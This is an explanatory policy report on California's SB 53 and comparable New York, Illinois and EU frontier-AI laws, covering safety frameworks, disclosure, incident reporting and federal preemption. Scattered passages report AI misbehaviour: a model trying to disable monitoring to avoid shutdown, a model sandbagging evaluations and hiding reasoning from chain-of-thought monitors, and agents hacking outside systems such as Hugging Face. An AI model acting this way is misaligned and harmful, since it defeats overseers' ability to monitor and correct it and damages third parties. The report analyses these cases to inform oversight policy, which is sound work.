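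| A federal agency lawfully uses a model in a way that kills 100 people | No, because lawful federal activity is exempt |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers the dangers that worried Yudkowsky, such as an AI escaping its builders' control, fairly well. Hibbard worried mainly that the builders would use AI to serve their own interests over everyone else's. A company that used an unreleased model to corner a market or swing an election could do enormous harm without killing anyone or destroying any property, and SB 53 would not require it to assess that risk.

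### The framework: a company writes its own rules

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website and keep to it. The framework has to cover ten topics, which include:

- how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, and what it does then
- how it reviews those decisions before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
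- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- how it manages risks from its own internal use, including a model that gets around its oversight

The remaining topics are national and industry standards, internal governance, and when the company will update the document.

The act requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic but sets no minimum level of safety, so a company with a thin approach can still comply. The quality of a single policy can also vary by topic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores policies that companies had already published, gave Anthropic's policy 90% for its plans to share test results with the people who should see them, and 50% for having outsiders replicate the tests.

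SB 53 adds a penalty for violating these voluntary documents. Before 2026, a company could abandon a published safety promise and suffer only embarrassment, but now a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework is breaking the law. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

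It also gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise less. A commitment to test "as appropriate" is harder to break, and harder to prove broken, than a precise one, such as testing for a particular ability every time training compute doubles. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. They must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so a company could loosen a rule and act under the looser version for up to a month before disclosing the change.

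### The transparency report: what comes with a release

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. Every developer must include basic information: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how involved third-party evaluators were, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can meet this requirement with a system card, the longer document that many companies already publish with a model. Companies may black out trade secrets and sensitive security details.

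The transparency report does not have to include the model's design, its size or the amount of computing used to train it. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires public documentation of training data. The transparency report also does not have to cover how many people use a model or how it affects them, although companies scored lowest on downstream impact in the Transparency Index. Of the four things early advocates of openness wanted outsiders to learn, SB 53 helps most with what a system can do and, through the framework, how its builders promise to behave, but it reveals very little about how the system works.

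A company may publish its transparency report at the same moment it releases the model, and no agency has to approve either one. Researchers may therefore be unable to find fault with the company's tests until people are already using the model. The report is required only when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving it to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. A company therefore never has to publish a report on a model it keeps in-house, however capable the model is.

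### Internal use: what the state learns in confidence

SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing.

This filing is most relevant to the early argument about takeoff. If AI begins to speed up AI research, it will do so first inside the companies, using models the public has not seen. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that biosecurity rules commonly cover research that never leaves the laboratory. They also cited a test of OpenAI's o1 in which evaluators led the model to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it acted on its goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases.

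California exempts the filing from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Because so few people can see it, the filing does not count as sousveillance by Mann's standard.

The summary may also arrive late. In the earlier worked example, a dangerous change took 30 days. On a quarterly schedule, a change that began the day after a filing could stay out of the summaries for about 90 days. A company must report some serious events much sooner, but a worrying increase in ability is not in itself a critical safety incident. Even after the office receives the summary, which the company writes itself, SB 53 gives the office no power to order the company to stop.

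A year after the act passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing it, that the act was not ready for AI that fully automates AI research. They also wanted the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They noted that during that year models had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

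The few people with the expertise to judge these filings move between the companies and the institutions around them. Cuéllar, one of the working group's three leaders, has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor to the Carnegie report now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Hibbard expected companies to capture their regulators and would probably have watched such moves. But these moves also give the state employees who understand the filings.

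### What a violation costs

A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement or breaking its own framework. Each penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million in about 17 hours, and one with $20 billion in annual revenue does so in less than half an hour. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit could damage a company's reputation or come up in other litigation, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about when to release a model.

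The ban on false statements may matter more than the size of the fine, because it covers anything a company says about catastrophic risk, not only its compulsory documents. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. It can therefore be wrong about a model without breaking the law, in many cases even if it did not investigate the model thoroughly.

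SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give academic researchers and start-ups cheap access to hardware. Outsiders need such hardware to study large models, and published text can't replace it. But this part of the act takes effect only if the state budget funds it, and the first step is a report on how to build the cluster.

### The precedents behind the law

The working group drew most of its lessons from industries in which companies knew about a danger before the public did. Cigarette manufacturers had their own research on smoking and health, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Federal law required a one-line warning on packets in 1966. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with reasonable accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The working group concluded that companies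 should have to disclose what they know and that independent experts should verify it.

The working group also looked for rules that had worked without crippling an industry, and chose pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as examples. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States made belts compulsory in new cars nine years later. The working group acknowledged that society has only a fraction of that time to regulate AI.

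The working group's remaining case, the early internet, is the closest to a takeoff. In 1988 a Cornell student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of his control and compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. Experts had warned about weak security for years, and the working group used the episode to argue for building in safety early. The episode also shows that a disclosure rule can do little once something is spreading, because every relevant authority could have watched the worm and still responded too slowly.

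The tobacco and oil cases support disclosure for dangers that develop over decades. A warning label that comes ten years late still saves the smokers who quit, but a late warning might not help with an AI that gets out of control. These precedents therefore justify SB 53 most clearly if AI's dangers build up slowly.

None of these cases comes from the literature on open AGI. The findings in SB 53 credit the working group, testimony at legislative hearings and the frameworks that AI companies had already adopted voluntarily. They don't mention Brin, Cascio, Hibbard or Goertzel. Wiener's announcement also traced the bill to the working group and to safety commitments made by companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hibbard's Volkswagen example makes a similar point to the example of cigarette companies hiding their research, but the similarity isn't evidence that one influenced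 the other.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was softened in much the same way as California's bill. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. She thought its obligations were broad but not specific enough, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026.

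The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out the full text of the rewritten act, which borrows California's thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. The introductory findings also largely match, including the hope that AI will improve wildfire forecasting. One small difference is that California's findings explain that incident reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous abilities emerge, while New York's mention only monitoring.

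New York's rules are a little stricter than California's. A company has to describe "in detail" how it handles each framework topic, and the state must agree to any alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists a new office in the Department of Financial Services among the law's main features. The office can write regulations and consider new disclosure duties, so New York can ask for more information without passing another law. That could matter a lot if the important facts about AI change every few months.

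Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the third state law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It again uses California's thresholds and definitions. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework until 1 January 2028. From that date they must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Illinois also requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that outsiders can compare them by computer.

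New York and Illinois will each publish a list of large frontier developers, which California lacks. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement, which gives the company's names, offices and contacts. A private company must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but a publicly traded one need name only owners of 50% or more, perhaps because securities law already makes big shareholders identify themselves. The statement does not cover what the developer is training.

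Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Levi and colleagues call them an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because companies that build frontier models will operate in all three states. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports from the signing that Pritzker's supporters had the same idea. The statutes support Davis Wright Tremaine's reading, since a company could write one framework and one transparency report for all three states and would mostly need to track different deadlines and offices.

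The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers "general-purpose AI models", roughly what Americans call foundation models. Bommasani and colleagues noted that providers must publish a summary of their training data, while much of the other information, including on risk mitigation, goes to authorities or to firms that build on the models. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and it applies regardless of a company's revenue. A well-funded laboratory with too little revenue to trigger California's heavier duties would therefore still face extra duties in Europe if it put such a model on the EU market.

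A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused when it appeared. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, their full safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They publish summaries of these documents only when needed to assess or reduce the risk. California, by contrast, requires companies to publish the main documents and give the state a small amount of additional information in confidence.

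| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds; exempts academic research at accredited New York universities | Same thresholds | General-purpose models on the EU market; heavier duties above 10^25 operations |
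| Public | Safety framework; transparency report at release | Same, plus a list of large developers | Same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| Filed with government, mostly in confidence | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports | Same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Same as New York | Notice that a model has passed the threshold; incident reports; technical documents on request; full safety documents from signatories |
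| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026; models already on sale in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Regulator's powers | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Office can write new rules; attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Attorney general can seek the same amounts as in New York | AI Office can demand information, test models and require a company to withdraw one; fines of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

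The most important difference, shown in the last row, is that only the EU's act explicitly lets a regulator take a general-purpose model off the market because it is dangerous. The three state laws let officials punish a company for failing to disclose something or for breaking its own promises. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million. Officials still have to use these powers in time, and the EU cannot withdraw a model that a company uses only in its own American offices.

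### Washington's attempts to override the states

In 2025 a provision in President Trump's budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July, eight days before Wiener announced the expanded SB 53. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state standards.

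An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federal law can generally displace a state law (pre-emption) only if Congress passes a statute or an agency issues a rule under powers Congress gave it. The White House was urging Congress to act by March 2026, according to Cooley.

The most notable bipartisan proposal came on 4 June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft would preempt state laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Three years is a long time in AI, even if the limit makes the draft look like a compromise.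 If the preemption covered frontier laws and began in January 2027, it would last until the end of 2029. New York's act would be suspended as soon as it took effect, and Illinois would miss its first two rounds of audits.

In late November 2026, SB 53 was in force and the dispute over federal pre-emption of state AI laws was still open. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that EPIC, a privacy organisation, had contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since the previous December.

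The states are open to a federal standard. All three laws let a company satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules by following a federal rule that the state has accepted as at least roughly as strict, and Illinois would also expect that rule to require independent audits. The states also use pre-emption themselves. SB 53 overrides city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

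They object to a federal law that removes their rules and replaces them with little. The working group also found a precedent for this in its history of tobacco, where weaker federal regulation pre-empted states that were trying to do more.

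## What do the published safety documents show, and what do they leave out?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its SB 53 framework on 19 December 2025, about two weeks before the act took effect and ahead of every other major developer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) listed the framework's subjects as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear risks, loss of control of a model, and the company's response to a safety incident. By September 2026 twelve developers had public safety frameworks, several of them older than the law. These documents cover some subjects much better than others.

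### Thresholds, mostly without numbers

Most frameworks follow one pattern. The company names a few dangerous abilities, describes the level at which each would become a serious problem, and sets out what it will do when a model gets there. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has levels called High and Critical. OpenAI explained before releasing its GPT-6 Astra model that a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

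- without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them
- given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish

That is clear enough for outsiders to argue about whether a model qualifies, but nobody has said how many systems count as "many". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international panel of scientists, found that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits common in aviation and nuclear power.

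Google DeepMind removed a number from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, the process at the centre of the argument about takeoff. An earlier version set the level at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", while the later version refers only to "historical rates". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) points out that DeepMind announced it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An outsider with a decent estimate of the speed of research could have used the old wording to tell DeepMind that it had crossed the threshold, but the new wording gives DeepMind far more room to disagree.

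AI companies mostly apply the thresholds themselves. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal experts helps decide which level a model has reached. Anthropic reviews a model before staff can use it widely, and has had Claude review the company's assessment of Claude's risks.

Anthropic also has two sets of promises. It wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, and its older, better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains in force. If SB 53 enforces only the compliance framework, Anthropic could break a promise that appears only in the older policy without breaking this part of the law.

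### What the companies have admitted

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the new precautions. The company encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored everything it did internally, and kept it from staff until it had passed a set of behavioural tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview gives the ratio but not the two totals, so readers cannot tell how many flags Astra received.

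OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra controls this text better than Sol did and is less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall. Even so, this is the least flattering result and probably the most useful, because every score in a system card assumes that the model was trying, and OpenAI has now reported that it cannot always tell.

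On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. This gave outsiders 27 days' notice of the release. SB 53 does not require such notice.

A week later, Anthropic published its own long document, the *Risk Report* (2026), which lays out an argument that outsiders can challenge piece by piece. It makes a series of claims, for example that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and then lists ways the argument could fail. One is that abilities might change suddenly as models grow, which was Yudkowsky's worry in 2008. Another is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

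The report also contained news:

- Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).
- Anthropic has an internal model, "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than its best public one. It does not plan to release it.
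- From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considered this the most serious thing in the report.
- In an estimated 2.7% of training episodes for two models, or more, the scoring process accidentally took in the model's chain of thought, according to a summary on the trading platform Webull. This can teach a model to write reasoning that earns good marks, which makes the reasoning less useful as evidence.

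Readers learned of the filter gap about four months after it closed and fifteen months after it opened. That is a long delay judged by the argument about time, although a company that wanted only to look good would have left the episode out. The newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had expected little from these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to. His view depended on the company not silently leaving out the worst, which nobody can check from the report itself.

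Anthropic writes these reports under its voluntary policy. SB 53 requires only summaries of a large developer's risk assessments when it releases a model. The most revealing document of the year therefore goes well beyond the legal minimum, and Anthropic could legally make the next one shorter.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The first public dispute over a company's compliance with SB 53 came five weeks after the act took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated a model as High for cybersecurity for the first time. It did so as a precaution, explaining that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

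OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs changes to AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had released such a model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

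OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the Midas Project had misread it. The company said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and had tried to clarify this in the system card. It said its tests and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release, and that the company could not prove the model lacked autonomy when an earlier, weaker model had already topped a benchmark for working independently.

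Whichever reading is right, OpenAI handled two uncertainties in opposite ways. It could not show that the model had dangerous cyber abilities, but assumed that it did. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy either, but there it relied on substitute tests and concluded that the model did not reach the threshold, so it did not have to apply the extra safeguards. A framework that specified what to assume when a test is inconclusive would have settled most of the argument.

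Publication allowed the Midas Project, a small group with no special access, to compare two documents, find an apparent contradiction and get an answer from OpenAI within days. This is close to sousveillance in Mann's sense, since the group needed nobody's permission. But the group could go no further, because OpenAI held the evidence on autonomy internally.

Only the attorney general could take it further under SB 53, and his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but the case centred on a July attack by OpenAI's experimental agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies.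 The caption cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. Older laws may prove the stronger check on what AI companies publish about safety, at least while SB 53's penalties stay at $1 million per violation.

### Promises that change quietly

The Midas Project could compare the framework with the release because the framework's text stayed the same for long enough, which is often not the case. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks that could be found and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn that a commitment had changed, and in which direction.

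Eight of the revisions came with such an account. Between them they contained 392 changes of substance:

| How the company's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified it, with its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the general subject but not what changed | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

Companies made roughly 300 changes to existing commitments, and three-quarters of these weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The total includes changes at xAI, which published no accounts of them. Companies also added 173 new commitments. They did not clearly announce 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

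A weakness of the coding is that no second person did it independently. Claude models did the first pass and all the reliability checks, and Zhu settled the disagreements. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies in the study. Two other Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an announcement was clear or vague. They agreed far more often, on 94% of the cases they both judged, about whether the company had mentioned a change at all. The 30% in the last row is therefore the most reliable figure.

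SB 53 was supposed to help, because it requires companies to publish a justification for any material change. Companies left changes unclear 60% of the time in the three revisions before the act took effect and 67% of the time in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to prove anything about the law's effect, but they show no sign of improvement. The share of changes that weakened a commitment went from 78% to 72%, so there is also no sign that legal liability made companies weaken their commitments faster.

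Zhu's explanation is that the act requires a justification for changes to a framework, while readers need a list of what changed. The simplest list is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic publishes redlines for most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy but did not for the largest, which loosened commitments it had made regardless of what its rivals did. It never mentioned some of the changes, including the removal of a promise to maintain a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has also removed the first three versions of its SB 53 framework from its website. A changelog remains, but readers can no longer check it against the texts.

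### Redactions, summaries and sealed filings

SB 53 lets a company redact parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The company must explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the act. It does not have to send the full text to anyone. The state could ask for it later, but when the document is published, only the company decides whether the redactions are justified.

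Anthropic goes somewhat further. In an earlier 2026 report on its Mythos Preview model, it said it had removed text that would help people misuse AI, or that would reveal commercial information without enough public benefit. An internal team saw the full version, and some outside reviewers were also to see it. Anthropic asked them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. A later version of its policy requires it to disclose when it has redacted text.

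Omissions from a summary are harder for readers to notice than redactions, because a company can leave a finding out without marking the gap or having to explain it. SB 53 relies on summaries for both the public risk assessments and the quarterly filings on internal use.

The act also exempts the state's copies of the internal-use summaries, reports of critical safety incidents and reports by covered employees from the public records law, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters. Journalists and groups like the Midas Project therefore cannot request them. Officials may share the incident reports with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), so elected politicians can in principle see those.

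### The models nobody outside can use

Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to mention it. The law would have required no more than a confidential filing, and even there the company has a great deal of freedom over what to include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what a developer must disclose about the models its staff use.

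A compromised or misaligned model that helps build the next one could insert flaws into code, distort safety research or poison its successor's training data. Charnock and colleagues listed questions for companies to answer, along with the objections they expected and ways around them.

| Subject | What a company might disclose | Why it might refuse | Suggested compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; the share of its computing that goes to running internal models | Rivals would learn its strategy and might speed up | Rounded figures, or publication after a short delay |
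| Use | How long models work without human steering; how many changes to training systems a human expert reviews | It exposes working methods and invites criticism | A general public account, with details for trusted outsiders |
| Safeguards | Whether anyone has tried to get a model past the monitors, and how | Attackers, or the model itself, could use the answer | A public summary, with details for regulators |

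They also wanted to know how many people have access and which uses the company forbids. They suggested updating the test scores with each major internal model or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

However, a company cannot disclose what it has not noticed. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misbehaviour by AI agents, cites the companies' own figures on monitoring. OpenAI's monitors had covered only 20% of samples in the training or testing runs behind two of its reported cases, and Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring did not cover all internal use. OpenAI has promised universal monitoring for Astra, which would be a real improvement if it keeps that promise.

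### Data and design

Hibbard and Cascio wanted outsiders to see the design of an AI. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose it, and design is the subject the published safety documents cover least.

The best measure of how much companies voluntarily disclose is still the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose 2024 edition California's working group had cited. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators covering how a model is made, the model itself and how it is used. The team, mostly from American universities, asked companies to submit reports and gathered public information on six that did not. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, nearly back to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall may be due to the team rewriting many indicators and adding new companies. Still, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI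 14 and Anthropic 5, and some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share. AI21 Labs, for instance, no longer published its training compute.

Companies disclosed the least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They were most willing to publish evaluations of abilities and risks, though often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions will look more capable than it is. The index came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot measure the law's results. Its findings do suggest that the act requires roughly what companies were already most willing to publish, and does not require the rest.

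Developers that release their models' weights score higher on average, but the difference comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, which average 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the more influential open developers, average 30. Anyone can download and run their models, though outsiders know little about how the companies made them. In making the early case for open source, Hibbard expected an open design to make its builders accountable, but that has not happened with these three companies.

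xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, California's training-data law. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable because they are secret, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

### How good are the reasons for secrecy?

Security is a strong reason to withhold details. A full account of how OpenAI's monitors work would help hackers get past them, and a future model might read it too. Security is a much weaker reason to withhold overall figures, such as the share of internal activity a company monitors or the number of staff who can use an unreleased model. These would be of little use to an attacker, and the public would learn a good deal from them. Secrecy can also weaken security by leaving flaws undiscovered. Charnock and colleagues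 describe how David Rein, of the independent evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

xAI's argument about trade secrets makes sense for datasets, which a rival could copy or imitate. It does nothing to justify vague accounts of how a framework has changed, because both versions of the framework were public anyway.

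The worry about rivals is the hardest to answer, because information is often sensitive for the same reason that it is important. If AI had doubled the pace of a company's research, both its competitors and any government worried about a takeoff would want to know. Critics of redaction can point to November 2026, when Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in assessing how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. But Anthropic has also published an average fourfold productivity gain among staff using Mythos Preview, so companies do not always treat such numbers as too dangerous to share.

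The obvious compromise is to show the most sensitive facts to a government but not to the public. SB 53 allows for this through quarterly filings, but the company decides what goes into them. Asking directly may not work either. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, and in November he complained that the company had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes his complaint that OpenAI had withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". No court has ruled on this yet, but if Bonta is right, then four months after the attack even a state with subpoena powers still didn't know everything that had happened.

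## Would the public learn of a serious AI incident?

Bonta could serve subpoenas on OpenAI because he already knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Incident-reporting laws exist so that officials do not have to rely on luck to learn of such incidents. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must tell the state within days. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems, but SB 53 covered none of the cases known by early September.

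### What SB 53 counts as an incident

The California Legislature wrote a definition with four parts, any one of which is enough:

1. Someone gains "unauthorized access" to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which takes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.
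3. There is a "loss of control" of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques" against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Under the first three parts, somebody must already have suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it until the theft led to an injury. If a developer lost control of a model and it broke one person's arm, that would count, because the injury need not be serious. Destroying $900 million of a company's data would not count unless the model had also deceived its developer. The act's chapter on employees uses a slightly wider definition, which also covers a theft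 of weights that damages property.

A California Assembly committee analysis said the reports would let the state track "severe or high-risk events". The final definition covers severe events but very few that are only high-risk. According to the San Francisco Public Press, lawmakers weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents before passing the bill.

Only the fourth part could produce a warning before anyone is hurt. But it depends on the developer detecting behavior that the model is hiding, and OpenAI has reported that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing.

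### From discovery to the yearly summary

A report goes through these steps:

1. The developer discovers the event. The deadline runs from this moment, so an incident that nobody notices has no deadline.
2. The developer decides whether the event meets the definition. No official takes part in this decision.
3. If it does, the developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend it later.
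4. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
5. The office reviews the report, and the office or the attorney general may pass it on to other officials.
6. From 1 January 2027, the office produces a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and added together, and sends it to the legislature and the governor.

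The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, most of which involve people who are already dead or injured. It therefore helps mainly when the harm is continuing or when a deceptive model is about to cause harm.

Members of the public can file reports too, but the office only has to review the ones from developers. Nobody outside government has a right to read either kind of report. CalMatters (2025) noted that even the versions that reach legislators may omit information that companies claim as trade secrets. The yearly report must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If there have been only one or two incidents, it will be hard to describe them usefully without identifying the company.

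The first yearly report may have nothing to describe. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote on 30 November, in the Center for European Policy Analysis article *AI Goes Off Script*, that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the definition.

### Shorter deadlines elsewhere, similar definitions

According to Fischer and Presta, New York and Illinois will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours at the start of 2027 but keep essentially the same definition of an incident. A company in New York will have to report a death sooner but still won't have to report a model's escape that hurts nobody.

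The EU's AI Act uses a different list, which covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count as well, but its guidance is not binding.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Death, injury or catastrophe; or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury |
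| New York and Illinois | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| European Union | Death or injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, serious property damage; perhaps cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" |

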